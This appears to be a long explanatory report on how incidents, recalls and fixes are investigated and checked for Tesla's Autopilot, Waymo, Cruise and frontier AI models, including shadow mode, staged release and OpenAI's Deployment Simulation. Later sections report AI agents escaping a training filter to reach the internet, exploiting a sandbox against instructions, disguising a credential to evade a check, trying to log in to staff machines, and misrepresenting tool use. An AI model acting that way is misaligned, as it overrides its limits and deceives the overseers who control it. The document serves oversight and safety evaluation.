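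To understand a single incident, someone has to read the records. Statistical agencies let approved researchers study individual tax and health records in secure rooms, and staff check the results before they leave the room. METR's visits to OpenAI resembled this, and Transluce will also work on site with OpenAI's equipment. But statistical agencies seldom have a commercial interest in what researchers find, whereas OpenAI checks findings about itself. A regulator or another neutral body could instead decide what to redact, after hearing the company's reasons.

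Companies also want time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is one of the principles OpenAI set out in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use. It is harder to justify for a pattern of harmful advice, because users could protect themselves if they knew about it. A fixed maximum delay would stop a company from postponing publication indefinitely.

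Outsiders also need to know that the records are complete. Each day, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash of its logs, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. This would not reveal the logs' contents, but an investigator could later use the hash to check that nobody had edited or deleted anything. The investigator could not use it to check whether the developer had recorded everything in the first place.

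### AI records and crash records

| What an investigator needs | Tesla crash | Frontier AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| A copy outside the company's control | Often, in the wreck | Seldom, beyond a user's chats or a target's own logs |
| What the system did | Logs and video, if they survive | Often a complete record of every action |
| Why it did it | What the software detected and planned | Written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading |
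| Power to demand answers | NHTSA, the NTSB and the courts | The EU's AI Office for models on its market, and the courts |
| The same system to test | Usually a similar car, perhaps with newer software | Public models, if still available; internal ones by permission |
| Exposure | NHTSA can demand mileage, but need not publish it | Occasional user totals that companies choose to release |
| A public list of incidents | Monthly, with many fields blacked out | No official list; anonymised state summaries from 2027 |

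METR had a more detailed record of the Hugging Face attack than any crash investigator gets from a car, but only because OpenAI invited it. Researchers who aren't invited have much less to work with than those who study cars. Electrek's reporters could connect nine deaths to driver assistance by matching crash reports to news stories, because even Tesla's redacted reports list the city, month and model of each crash. California's annual summary will omit such details, so nobody will be able to match it to news stories.

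## Fixes that can be required and checked

Outsiders who discover a failure usually cannot repair it, because only the company can change its own software. When a company announces a fix, four separate claims may be at stake:

1. Someone had the power to require the fix.
2. The company delivered it to the affected systems.
3. The fix stays in place, so neither users nor the company undo it.
4. The fix works, so failures become rarer for the same exposure.

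A required safety fix may be installed and still achieve little if users disable it or it doesn't work. Tesla's Autopilot recall of December 2023, numbered 23V-838, has produced a good public record of whether the fix was required, installed, left in use and effective.

### What Tesla conceded

American law requires a carmaker to fix a safety defect at no cost to the owner, whether the company or the regulator, NHTSA, finds it, as The Auto Channel's *NHTSA OFFICIAL RECALL SUMMARY NOVEMBER 19-25 2023* (2023) explains. If the company refuses, NHTSA can hold a public meeting, make a final decision that the defect exists and order a recall. If it decides after a hearing that a remedy is inadequate, it can order further action. The company can challenge a recall order in court, where NHTSA has to prove the defect. In the 1980s the US government sued General Motors to force a recall of cars whose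 rear brakes could lock, and lost. Both sides therefore have reasons to negotiate.

NHTSA and Tesla met several times between 16 October and 4 December 2023 to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions and its expectation that Tesla would issue a voluntary recall. Tesla decided on the recall on 5 December. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) gives the reason as "the interest of resolving" the investigation. NHTSA never ordered the recall, but Tesla knew that the agency could try to.

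Tesla estimated that all 2,031,220 cars had the defect. It described the defect narrowly, writing that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It did not say that the design had contributed to any crash, and it gave no cause in the space provided. Tesla and the regulator had agreed on a recall but not on what was wrong, and the filing set no target, such as a lower crash rate, for judging the remedy later.

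### What reached the cars

Over-the-air delivery of the fix was fast. Tesla listed 1,821,966 cars (89.7%) as remedied in its report for the first quarter of 2024, and 2,007,492 (98.8%) in the report it filed in January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a garage visit often leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired.

Some of the 23,728 cars still waiting for the remedy probably no longer exist. Tesla reported that none of the recalled cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe of two million cars built over 11 years.

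The word "remedied" also covers different changes in different cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy's five parts:

| Problem | Tesla's change | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that Autosteer is off | An option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk; overriding the steering then also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road; drivers can switch it on and off |
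| Drivers use Autopilot off motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls | None described |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after switching it on | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed its sensitivity and timing |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot | The number depends on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
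| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Tesla is slow to suspend Autopilot for inattentive drivers. Three strikes for inattention lead to one forced shutdown, and by NHTSA's description, a driver would collect at least nine strikes before losing Autopilot for a week.

### Whether the remedy stayed in place

The single-pull option was meant to prevent crashes like the 111 in which drivers accidentally switched off Autosteer while cruise control kept the car moving. It can help only drivers who turn it on, and drivers who do not know they might confuse the two modes have little reason to look for it in a menu. NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change the setting while the car was moving. If one owner in ten used the option, this part of the remedy would protect about 10% of the cars, but Tesla's reports would still show 98.8% as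 remedied. NHTSA asked for weekly counts of cars with the option on and off, but has not published them.

Tesla itself changed another part of the remedy, the extra monitoring after a driver starts Autopilot. The change may have improved the remedy, for example by cutting false alarms. But a company can also weaken a remedy through an over-the-air update, and owners might not notice. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain why it made each change and how it affected the remedy.

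### Whether the remedy worked

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes of cars that already had the remedy, early test results, and parts of the remedy that owners could decline or reverse.

NHTSA had found 20 such crashes, none of them with a reported injury. In nine, the front of the car had hit something in its path. In six, the car had lost its grip on the road, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer. These were the same three groups that NHTSA had identified before the recall, and in almost the same proportions:

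| Type of crash | Before the recall (467 crashes) | With the remedy (20 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 45% | 45% |
| Loss of grip | 31% | 30% |
| Accidental override | 24% | 25% |

If the single-pull option had worked much better than the rest of the remedy, the share of accidental overrides should have fallen. Twenty crashes are too few to rule out such a fall, because the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The proportions would also have stayed the same if the remedy had reduced every type of crash by the same percentage.

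The crash counts are more hopeful. In the 13 months to August 2023 NHTSA reviewed 216 crashes of these three types, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes happened in the four and a half months after the recall, or between four and five a month. However, many cars received the remedy only partway through that period, Tesla sometimes reported crashes months late, and NHTSA called its analysis preliminary. Drivers may also have used Autopilot less after the publicity. The fall therefore can't be taken as a measure of how well the remedy worked. Nor can the fact that 20 crashes still happened, because nobody had promised that the remedy would prevent them all.

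For each week after the recall, NHTSA requested the miles driven with Autopilot on in cars with the remedy and in cars still waiting for it. These data would help show whether the remedy reduced crashes. The update took months to reach every car, so the two groups were on the road at the same time, in the same weather and amid the same news coverage. Comparing their crash rates would give much better evidence than comparing 2024 with 2023. The groups might still differ, since owners who are slow to install updates may also drive less or have older cars.

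The agency's own tests were narrower than some accounts suggest. Its engineers blocked the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. That is a bad result where drivers cover the camera, but it doesn't show that the remedy did nothing when the camera was uncovered. Fortune (2024) quotes Koopman's harsher view that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". The limits in the table of changes partly support his view, though he was judging the company's motives as well as its software.

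More than two years later, in September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transport secretary whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the camera obstructed or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. He cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Videos that people choose to film and share cannot show how common this is, but they are a reason to test whether the monitoring detects a sleeping driver.

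Tesla also released two updates outside the recall that related to the same crashes, one meant to reduce loss of control on wet roads and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes where all traffic must turn. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall and wanted to know why the recall left them out. A company does not have to notify owners of an ordinary update or report each quarter how many cars have it, as it does for a recall. Separate updates also make the recall remedy harder to evaluate, because a fall in wet-road crashes could be due to the remedy or to the update.

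Tesla's answers were due on 1 July 2024. By early December 2026, 31 months after opening the query, NHTSA had announced no result. Such inquiries can be slow; the agency took more than 26 months to close another, about brakes and steering that lost power assistance after a recall. Until NHTSA reports on the Tesla query, the public won't know whether the remedy, which Tesla delivered to nearly all the cars, made them safer.

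### Three other fixes

The power-steering recall was easier to judge. According to The EV Report, Tesla traced the fault to excess voltage that could overstress parts on a circuit board, and NHTSA closed its case after complaints declined. Engineers could check that the update kept the voltage down without predicting how drivers would behave.

An update can fail to fix a known fault even when every vehicle receives it. Waymo installed its school-bus update in every robotaxi by November 2025, and no passenger could decline it. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA was examining in its new recall query came after the remedy date. Waymo has driven for a year since then, which may partly explain this. But passing a stopped school bus breaks a clear rule, so the continuing violations show that the update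 did not eliminate the fault. Comparing violations per school bus encountered before and after the update would show whether it helped.

Tesla never recalled Actually Smart Summon. Before NHTSA closed its investigation of the feature, Tesla released software updates meant to improve how it handled obstacles, blocked cameras and moving gates, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

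| Fix | Required? | Delivered? | Stays in place? | Works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | Recall under pressure from an investigation | 98.8% of cars | Only partly | NHTSA has not said |
| Power steering | Recall; Tesla denied that the investigation prompted it | Over the air | No sign of a reversal | Probably; complaints fell |
| Waymo and school buses | Recall after an investigation | Whole fleet | Passengers cannot change it | Not fully |
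| Actually Smart Summon | No | Yes, but with no public count | Not known | Incidents were rare and minor |

### Approval before release

All of these cases began after the cars were on the road. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, usually without prior approval from NHTSA (Protos, *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit*, 2026). On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial use in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an audit the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). It will examine how far Tesla's certification depended on deciding that some standards did not apply to such a car. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox instead obtained a formal exemption before it began commercial service in July.

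The European Union's system of prior approval lets a national authority provisionally approve technology that existing rules do not cover, if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. The Dutch approval of FSD applies in the Netherlands, and other member states may choose to accept it. For approval across the EU, the member states vote on a decision by the European Commission. Digital Trends reports that Germany backs approval. If the Commission refuses, the Dutch approval ends after six months.

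Type approval makes a fix easier to require, because an authority can withhold approval until the maker changes the product. It also helps keep the fix in place. Under United Nations rules that the EU applies, a carmaker must check whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, get the approval extended before releasing the update. Inspectors can read an identification number from the car to see whether its software is approved. An American regulator has no such way to check whether a Tesla still has the Autopilot remedy as Tesla first delivered it.

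Approval is weaker evidence that a system works. No authority can wait for hundreds of millions of test miles to measure a death rate, so it must rely on track tests, inspections of the maker's processes and records from places where people already use the system. If European authorities rely on American mileage, American road users have already taken the risk of producing it. Approval also delays good updates along with bad ones, the drawback Wildavsky warned about.

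China has chosen testing before deployment for higher levels of automation. Its standard GB 44721-2026, published in July and in force from 1 July 2027, covers Levels 3 and 4. Digital Trends reports that the standard sets performance requirements for responding to hazards and calls for confirmatory tests by outside organisations. It does not apply to FSD, which is a Level 2 system.

### Who can order an AI model changed

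The European Commission has the broadest explicit power over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, its AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue", much like NHTSA's meetings with Tesla, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

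No request to withdraw a model had become public by early December. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Like the EU's reporting duty, these powers may not cover a prototype that stays inside the company. A recall would have little effect on open weights because people have already copied them.

Data protection law, which is older than AI regulation, has already forced changes to a chatbot. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about age. The authority had required these changes and could see that OpenAI had made them. But users answered the age question themselves,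 so the authority could not tell from its presence whether it kept young children out.

The US federal government has no recall law for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in 2021 it made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built from its users' pictures. That is a strong remedy, but it depends on the company having broken consumer law, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has deceived no one.

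The states have mostly chosen transparency. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish required documents, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. The law doesn't let any official order a model off the market. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California may still obtain a court order requiring OpenAI to change its conduct through its lawsuit against the company, but that could take years.

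Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police". It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so an auditor who finds a failed fix can report it but cannot require the company to correct it.

### Pauses that companies chose

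AI companies have imposed most fixes on themselves. The simplest is a rollback, which restores a version that already has a track record in deployment, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A pause is harder to evaluate because it prevents harm only while it lasts, and its longer-term value depends on what the company changes before resuming.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to block internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run. According to the Press Trust of India, it then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools.

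The second incident came 23 days after OpenAI ended the first hold. It shows that the August changes were not enough to keep agents off the internet, but they may still have worked as designed, because the second incident may have involved a different run and a different weakness. OpenAI noticed it much faster than it had noticed the one in July, which suggests that its monitoring had improved.

OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. By 1 December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra as an agent that could use tools, so the pause had apparently ended for at least that model. Anthropic also stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. Nobody outside either company had the power to decide whether its confidence in its safeguards was justified. Both companies gave up time in a competitive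 market without a legal order, which is good evidence that they took the incidents seriously, but not that the changes they made during the pauses worked.

### Commitments that a company can rewrite

A company can also promise in advance to pause. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development or delaying release whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one built around published safety goals and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

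Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. This is a reasonable objection to a promise that binds only one company. But the new condition may seldom allow a pause. The leading model changes so often that a company would rarely be sure of a significant lead, and the pledge would be weakest when competition was closest.

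The pauses in the summer of 2026 show that Anthropic will sometimes stop risky work without the old pledge, but outsiders have lost a rule they could hold it to. Before February, they could argue that a model's abilities had outrun its safeguards and that Anthropic had promised to stop in that case. Now the company can agree that the safeguards fall short and reply that its competitors are too close for it to stop.

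SB 53 gives some legal force to the pledges a large developer puts in its published framework, because breaking the framework can bring a penalty. The developer can still remove a pledge, and California can't make it restore one. But if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. NHTSA similarly asked Tesla why it had changed the monitoring in its remedy.

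### Who checks an AI fix

The company that wrote a fix is usually the first to test it, and often the only one able to. It also has strong commercial reasons to believe that the fix works. Its tests are more convincing if it decides beforehand what would count as failure. For example, a developer that has closed one route by which its AI system could reach the internet could state in advance how it will look for other routes, how many attempts it will make and what result would keep the system switched off.

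Staff could test OpenAI's alarm for unintended internet contact in this way, by instructing agents to reach a harmless outside server and counting how many attempts the alarm catches. By the 3/*n* rule, if the alarm caught all of 30 attempts, its miss rate would be below 10% with 95% confidence. If it caught all of 3,000, the rate would be below 0.1%. The result would apply only to attempts like those in the test. Agents may find routes that the alarm's designers did not think of, so other people should choose at least some of the test routes.

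Outsiders can already do part of this work. AISI can rerun a test on a new model, and METR's team inside Anthropic can look at how the company verifies its own fixes, though METR could not make Anthropic write a better fix if it reported that one had failed. NHTSA could order a better remedy for Autopilot, but only after establishing that the one Tesla delivered was inadequate.

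## Shadow mode and staged release as ways to learn with less exposure

If a company finds a fault before its customers do, it doesn't have to recall the product or trace the harm. But private testing can't find every fault. In testimony on self-driving cars, RAND (2018) warned that there was no proven, practical way to test their safety before widespread use, and that driving them on real roads improves them but puts people at risk.

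Companies use two techniques to ease this conflict. In shadow mode, they run new software on real inputs without letting it act, and compare its choices with what people did. In staged release, they first give access to a small group that they monitor, and expand access only after checks.

### How shadow mode works

In a car, shadow mode has six steps:

1. A customer drives as usual, while the cameras feed both the installed software and a candidate version.
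2. The candidate chooses what it would do, such as braking. The car records the choice but does not carry it out.
3. The car compares the candidate's choice with what the driver did, or with the installed software's choice.
4. If they differ in a way that engineers have asked to hear about, the car saves the video and sensor readings and sends them to the company. Engineers call the rule for this a trigger.
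5. Engineers work out which choice was right and add the corrected example, with others like it, to the training data.
6. They retrain the candidate, send it back to the cars and start again.

Suppose a candidate software version, running in shadow mode, would wrongly brake for a bridge's shadow once every 1,000 miles. In 10 million miles of ordinary driving, the cars would record about 10,000 cases in which the candidate would have braked and the driver did not. The cars would not brake in response, and the company would know exactly how many miles they had driven. By contrast, the public has only a count of complaints about phantom braking.

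### What Tesla has said and what outsiders can confirm

Musk announced shadow mode in October 2016 as a way to record when the software would have avoided or caused accidents if it had been driving (Chapman (2016)). Tesla described it more fully in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018. Tesla wrote that it runs features in the background of hundreds of thousands of customers' cars and compares them with Autopilot and with how people drive. It also reported no autonomous-mode testing on California's public roads in 2017, so it was relying on its customers' driving while competitors tested their own cars.

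Musk indicated that the network learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). The reporter had asked experts for years how much Tesla used shadow mode, and none of them knew.

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's self-driving work, gave the most detailed account in 2021. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that Tesla used shadow mode to prepare for driving with cameras alone. Over four months, the team developed more than 200 triggers, such as a disagreement between the cameras and the radar. After seven rounds, it had a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects. According to Dynamically Typed, the team also turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions.

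Outsiders have confirmed some of this. IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard* cites an engineer, known as Green, who studied salvaged Teslas and found that they send the company recordings of up to several minutes. The Drive reports that a car can start recording when the driver's actions differ from what its software predicted. But outsiders can't tell how often candidate software disagreed with drivers, or whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

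Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* states that the company collects these video clips "only in limited scenarios". The "billions of miles" in its 2018 letter are therefore miles in which a trigger could have fired, and Tesla's engineers see only the clips that triggers select. A fault can stay hidden for any number of miles if nobody has thought of a trigger for it. Karpathy said triggers were hard to automate because a person has to realise, for example, that driving into a tunnel might be difficult.

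Passing seven rounds also didn't settle whether the cameras were ready. Karpathy called the camera network a hundred times better than the radar and showed it tracking vehicles through dust and snow. Within months, complaints of phantom braking were rising, though NHTSA has not established that the switch to cameras caused the braking.

### What happens after the software acts

Suppose a Tesla is going 25 metres per second (56 mph) behind a lorry. In the next lane, a van is 15 metres behind the Tesla and going 28 metres per second. The Tesla's driver lets the van pass, but the candidate software would have pulled out in front of it, so the car records a disagreement.

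To judge the candidate's choice, an engineer can simulate the Tesla moving into the next lane while the van continues as it did in the recording. The van closes the gap at 3 metres per second and reaches the Tesla after five seconds. A four-second simulation would find no collision, and one longer than five seconds would find one, but that result might also be wrong because a real van driver would have reacted. He might have eased off harmlessly, or braked so hard that the car behind hit him. The recording can't show which, because the Tesla never pulled out in front of him.

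*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) identifies this blind spot in NAVSIM, a research benchmark that scores four seconds of driving against recorded traffic. Researchers call such tests open-loop, as opposed to closed-loop tests, in which the software's choices change what happens next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test evaluates software in situations a skilled driver got into, while a closed-loop test uses situations the software creates for itself.

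Small errors can also add up. Suppose the candidate's plan drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second. In shadow mode the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so each new plan starts there and each error looks trivial. A typical American motorway lane leaves about 90 centimetres on either side of a car, so if the candidate were driving and did not correct the drift, the car would reach the line in about nine seconds.

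*LaWanle* (2026) cites simulated emergencies, modelled on European crash tests, in which two research systems faced a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. The systems collided in 89% and 93% of runs, although such systems can score well in open-loop tests. Emergencies are much harder than ordinary driving, and neither system is a commercial product, so the figures aren't estimates of how FSD would perform.

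Open-loop results are still useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports a correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and scores in a closed-loop simulator. A candidate that does badly in shadow mode is therefore probably a bad driver, and the company can reject it without exposing anyone to it. Good results are weaker evidence, because the candidate may still fail in situations its own actions create.

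Shadow mode also leaves out the driver's reaction to the software. In the example, she might have grabbed the wheel halfway through the lane change, or she might not have been looking after a month of good lane changes. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, supervisors who have mentally tuned out can take tens of seconds to regain awareness of the road. In shadow mode the human is driving, so the company learns nothing about how well she would supervise the software. NHTSA found Autopilot's defect in driver supervision.

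Drivers are an imperfect standard too. In February 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because FSD Beta could roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Many drivers do the same, so comparing the software with them might have shown no disagreement.

### How Tesla chose the first drivers of FSD Beta

Staged release lets the software act, which reveals some of what shadow mode misses. Tesla began sending FSD Beta to a small group of owners in October 2020. In September 2021 it let other buyers apply and gave them a safety score based on hard braking, sharp turning, following too closely, forward-collision warnings and forced Autopilot shutdowns. The first applicants it accepted had perfect scores over seven days. Tesla then lowered the pass mark in steps, and in November 2022 it offered the software to every North American buyer.

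Choosing careful drivers protects the public during the trial, but it also makes the software look safer than it will be with ordinary drivers. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 5,000 miles. Careful drivers who miss one error in 200 would crash once per million miles, while ordinary drivers who miss one in 20 would crash once per 100,000 miles, so the trial would understate the later crash rate tenfold. Tesla could partly avoid this by counting the software's errors as well as the crashes. The score was also an indirect way to choose supervisors, because only the Autopilot shutdowns measured how people behave when software is driving.

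A small group also drives too few miles to find rare faults. If a fault occurs with probability *p* per mile, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* miles is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

The table gives that chance over two weeks if each car drives 10 FSD miles a day. The middle group is the size of the October 2021 recall, and the largest is all of Tesla's paying FSD customers in late 2026.

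| Cars | Miles in two weeks | Fault once per 10,000 miles | Once per million miles | Once per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140,000 | Almost certain | 13% | 0.1% |
| 11,704 | 1.6 million | Almost certain | 81% | 1.6% |
| 1.7 million | 238 million | Almost certain | Almost certain | 91% |

Staged release is therefore good at catching frequent faults before they reach everyone. How well it catches rare faults depends on how fast the company widens access. By the 3/*n* rule, if one group has no failures and the next drives *g* times as many miles, the next group could have up to 3*g* failures before anyone stops the release. That is up to about six failures if the miles double, and up to about 5,100 if the release goes straight from 1,000 cars to 1.7 million. Smaller steps help only if the company hears about failures before taking the next step, and Tesla has learned of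 some crashes months late.

Testing in stages also didn't prevent a larger recall. In February 2023, after more than two years of widening access to FSD Beta, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because the software could behave unsafely at junctions, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane.

### How driverless services widened their areas

Driverless services usually limit where their cars go, rather than who supervises them. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, dropped its waiting list in San Francisco in June 2024, and began taking public passengers on freeways in November 2025. Each step adds conditions that the earlier record hardly covers. For example, even ten million miles in sunny Arizona would provide little evidence of how well the cars handle fog on a San Francisco hill.

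A driverless service does show what its cars' own actions cause. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In shadow mode, the same software might have logged a decision to pull over, but with no one under the car, the log would not have shown the harm that decision could cause.

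Less than two months before the crash, Cruise had won permission to charge for rides across the city at all hours. California had the power to reverse a step that had gone wrong, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. But in Austin, Texas, where Tesla launched its robotaxi service in June 2025, city officials told Fortune (2025) that they had no authority to regulate the cars.

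Tesla began its Austin robotaxi service with human safety monitors on board. *Tesla FSD Production Deployment*, an unsigned compilation, puts the fleet at about 31 cars and dates the first rides without a monitor to January 2026, with chase cars following. Koopman and Wagner (2016) provide a benchmark for such a fleet in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. New York's 13,437 licensed taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. Showing that a robotaxi does no worse would take at least three times 134 million miles, or about 400 million. At the same annual mileage per car as the taxis, 31 cars would need about 185 years to drive that far, compared with about five months for New York's whole taxi fleet.

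### Replaying old conversations through a new model

AI developers can do something close to shadow mode with stored conversations. OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
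2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds.
5. Treat those counts as a forecast. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dated August 2025 to March 2026. They used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered these forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards with an improved method, but did not look at the real outcomes until they had registered the revision. They made the forecasts for the earlier versions retrospectively.

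Deployment Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the releases, the team could compare it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had previously caused trouble, in 13 cases where a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 cases (92%), and the usual test in seven (54%). In its one miss, Deployment Simulation predicted less sexual content from GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

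Predicting actual rates was harder. These are four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of reply | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

For harassment, assuming no change would have been more accurate. Across all 20 categories, Deployment Simulation was no better on average than assuming no change, though it did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

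The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between their test set-up and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. They estimate that with a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

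An automated search of the simulated replies would also have found calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. This is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault, and the researchers ran the search in retrospect.

Like Tesla's shadow mode, a replay doesn't show the consequences of the candidate's output. The candidate writes one reply that nobody reads, so the reply can't make the user angrier, more trusting or more dependent. That might partly explain why the forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low, although the set-up might also be a cause. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

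Rare failures also go undetected. OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. On a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a fault just below that limit would occur almost 500 times a day. A new kind of misbehaviour had to be more common, at about one in 35,000, for the team to expect to spot it, because they assumed they would notice a fault reliably only after ten examples.

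Replays have a clear advantage over traditional tests because models rarely classify them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all traditional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what a file contains or how a website responds. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another AI model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding agents. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all these resources, it did so 49.5%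 of the time, which is close to guessing.

### A trial among OpenAI's own staff

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some employees a model that could work alone for very long periods. The trial resembled a staged release, with few users and close monitoring, and it revealed behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the public submission. In another case it disguised a login credential to get past an automatic check while trying to obtain other contestants' private solutions. OpenAI concluded that monitoring single actions was not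 enough, because an unacceptable sequence could consist of steps that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement is debatable, because in one of the missed cases the model tried, without a good reason, to log in to other employees' machines.

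This is a good example of learning from a small release: OpenAI saw the failures, stopped, and checked its fixes before continuing. The evidence that the fixes worked is weaker. The replays covered only failures OpenAI already knew about, and it reported no serious breach of the safeguards in "several weeks" without saying how many hours the agents had worked. It published the account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. Those agents were taking a test rather than working for employees, so success in one internal setting did not protect the company in another.

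### Selected partners for Astra's hacking abilities

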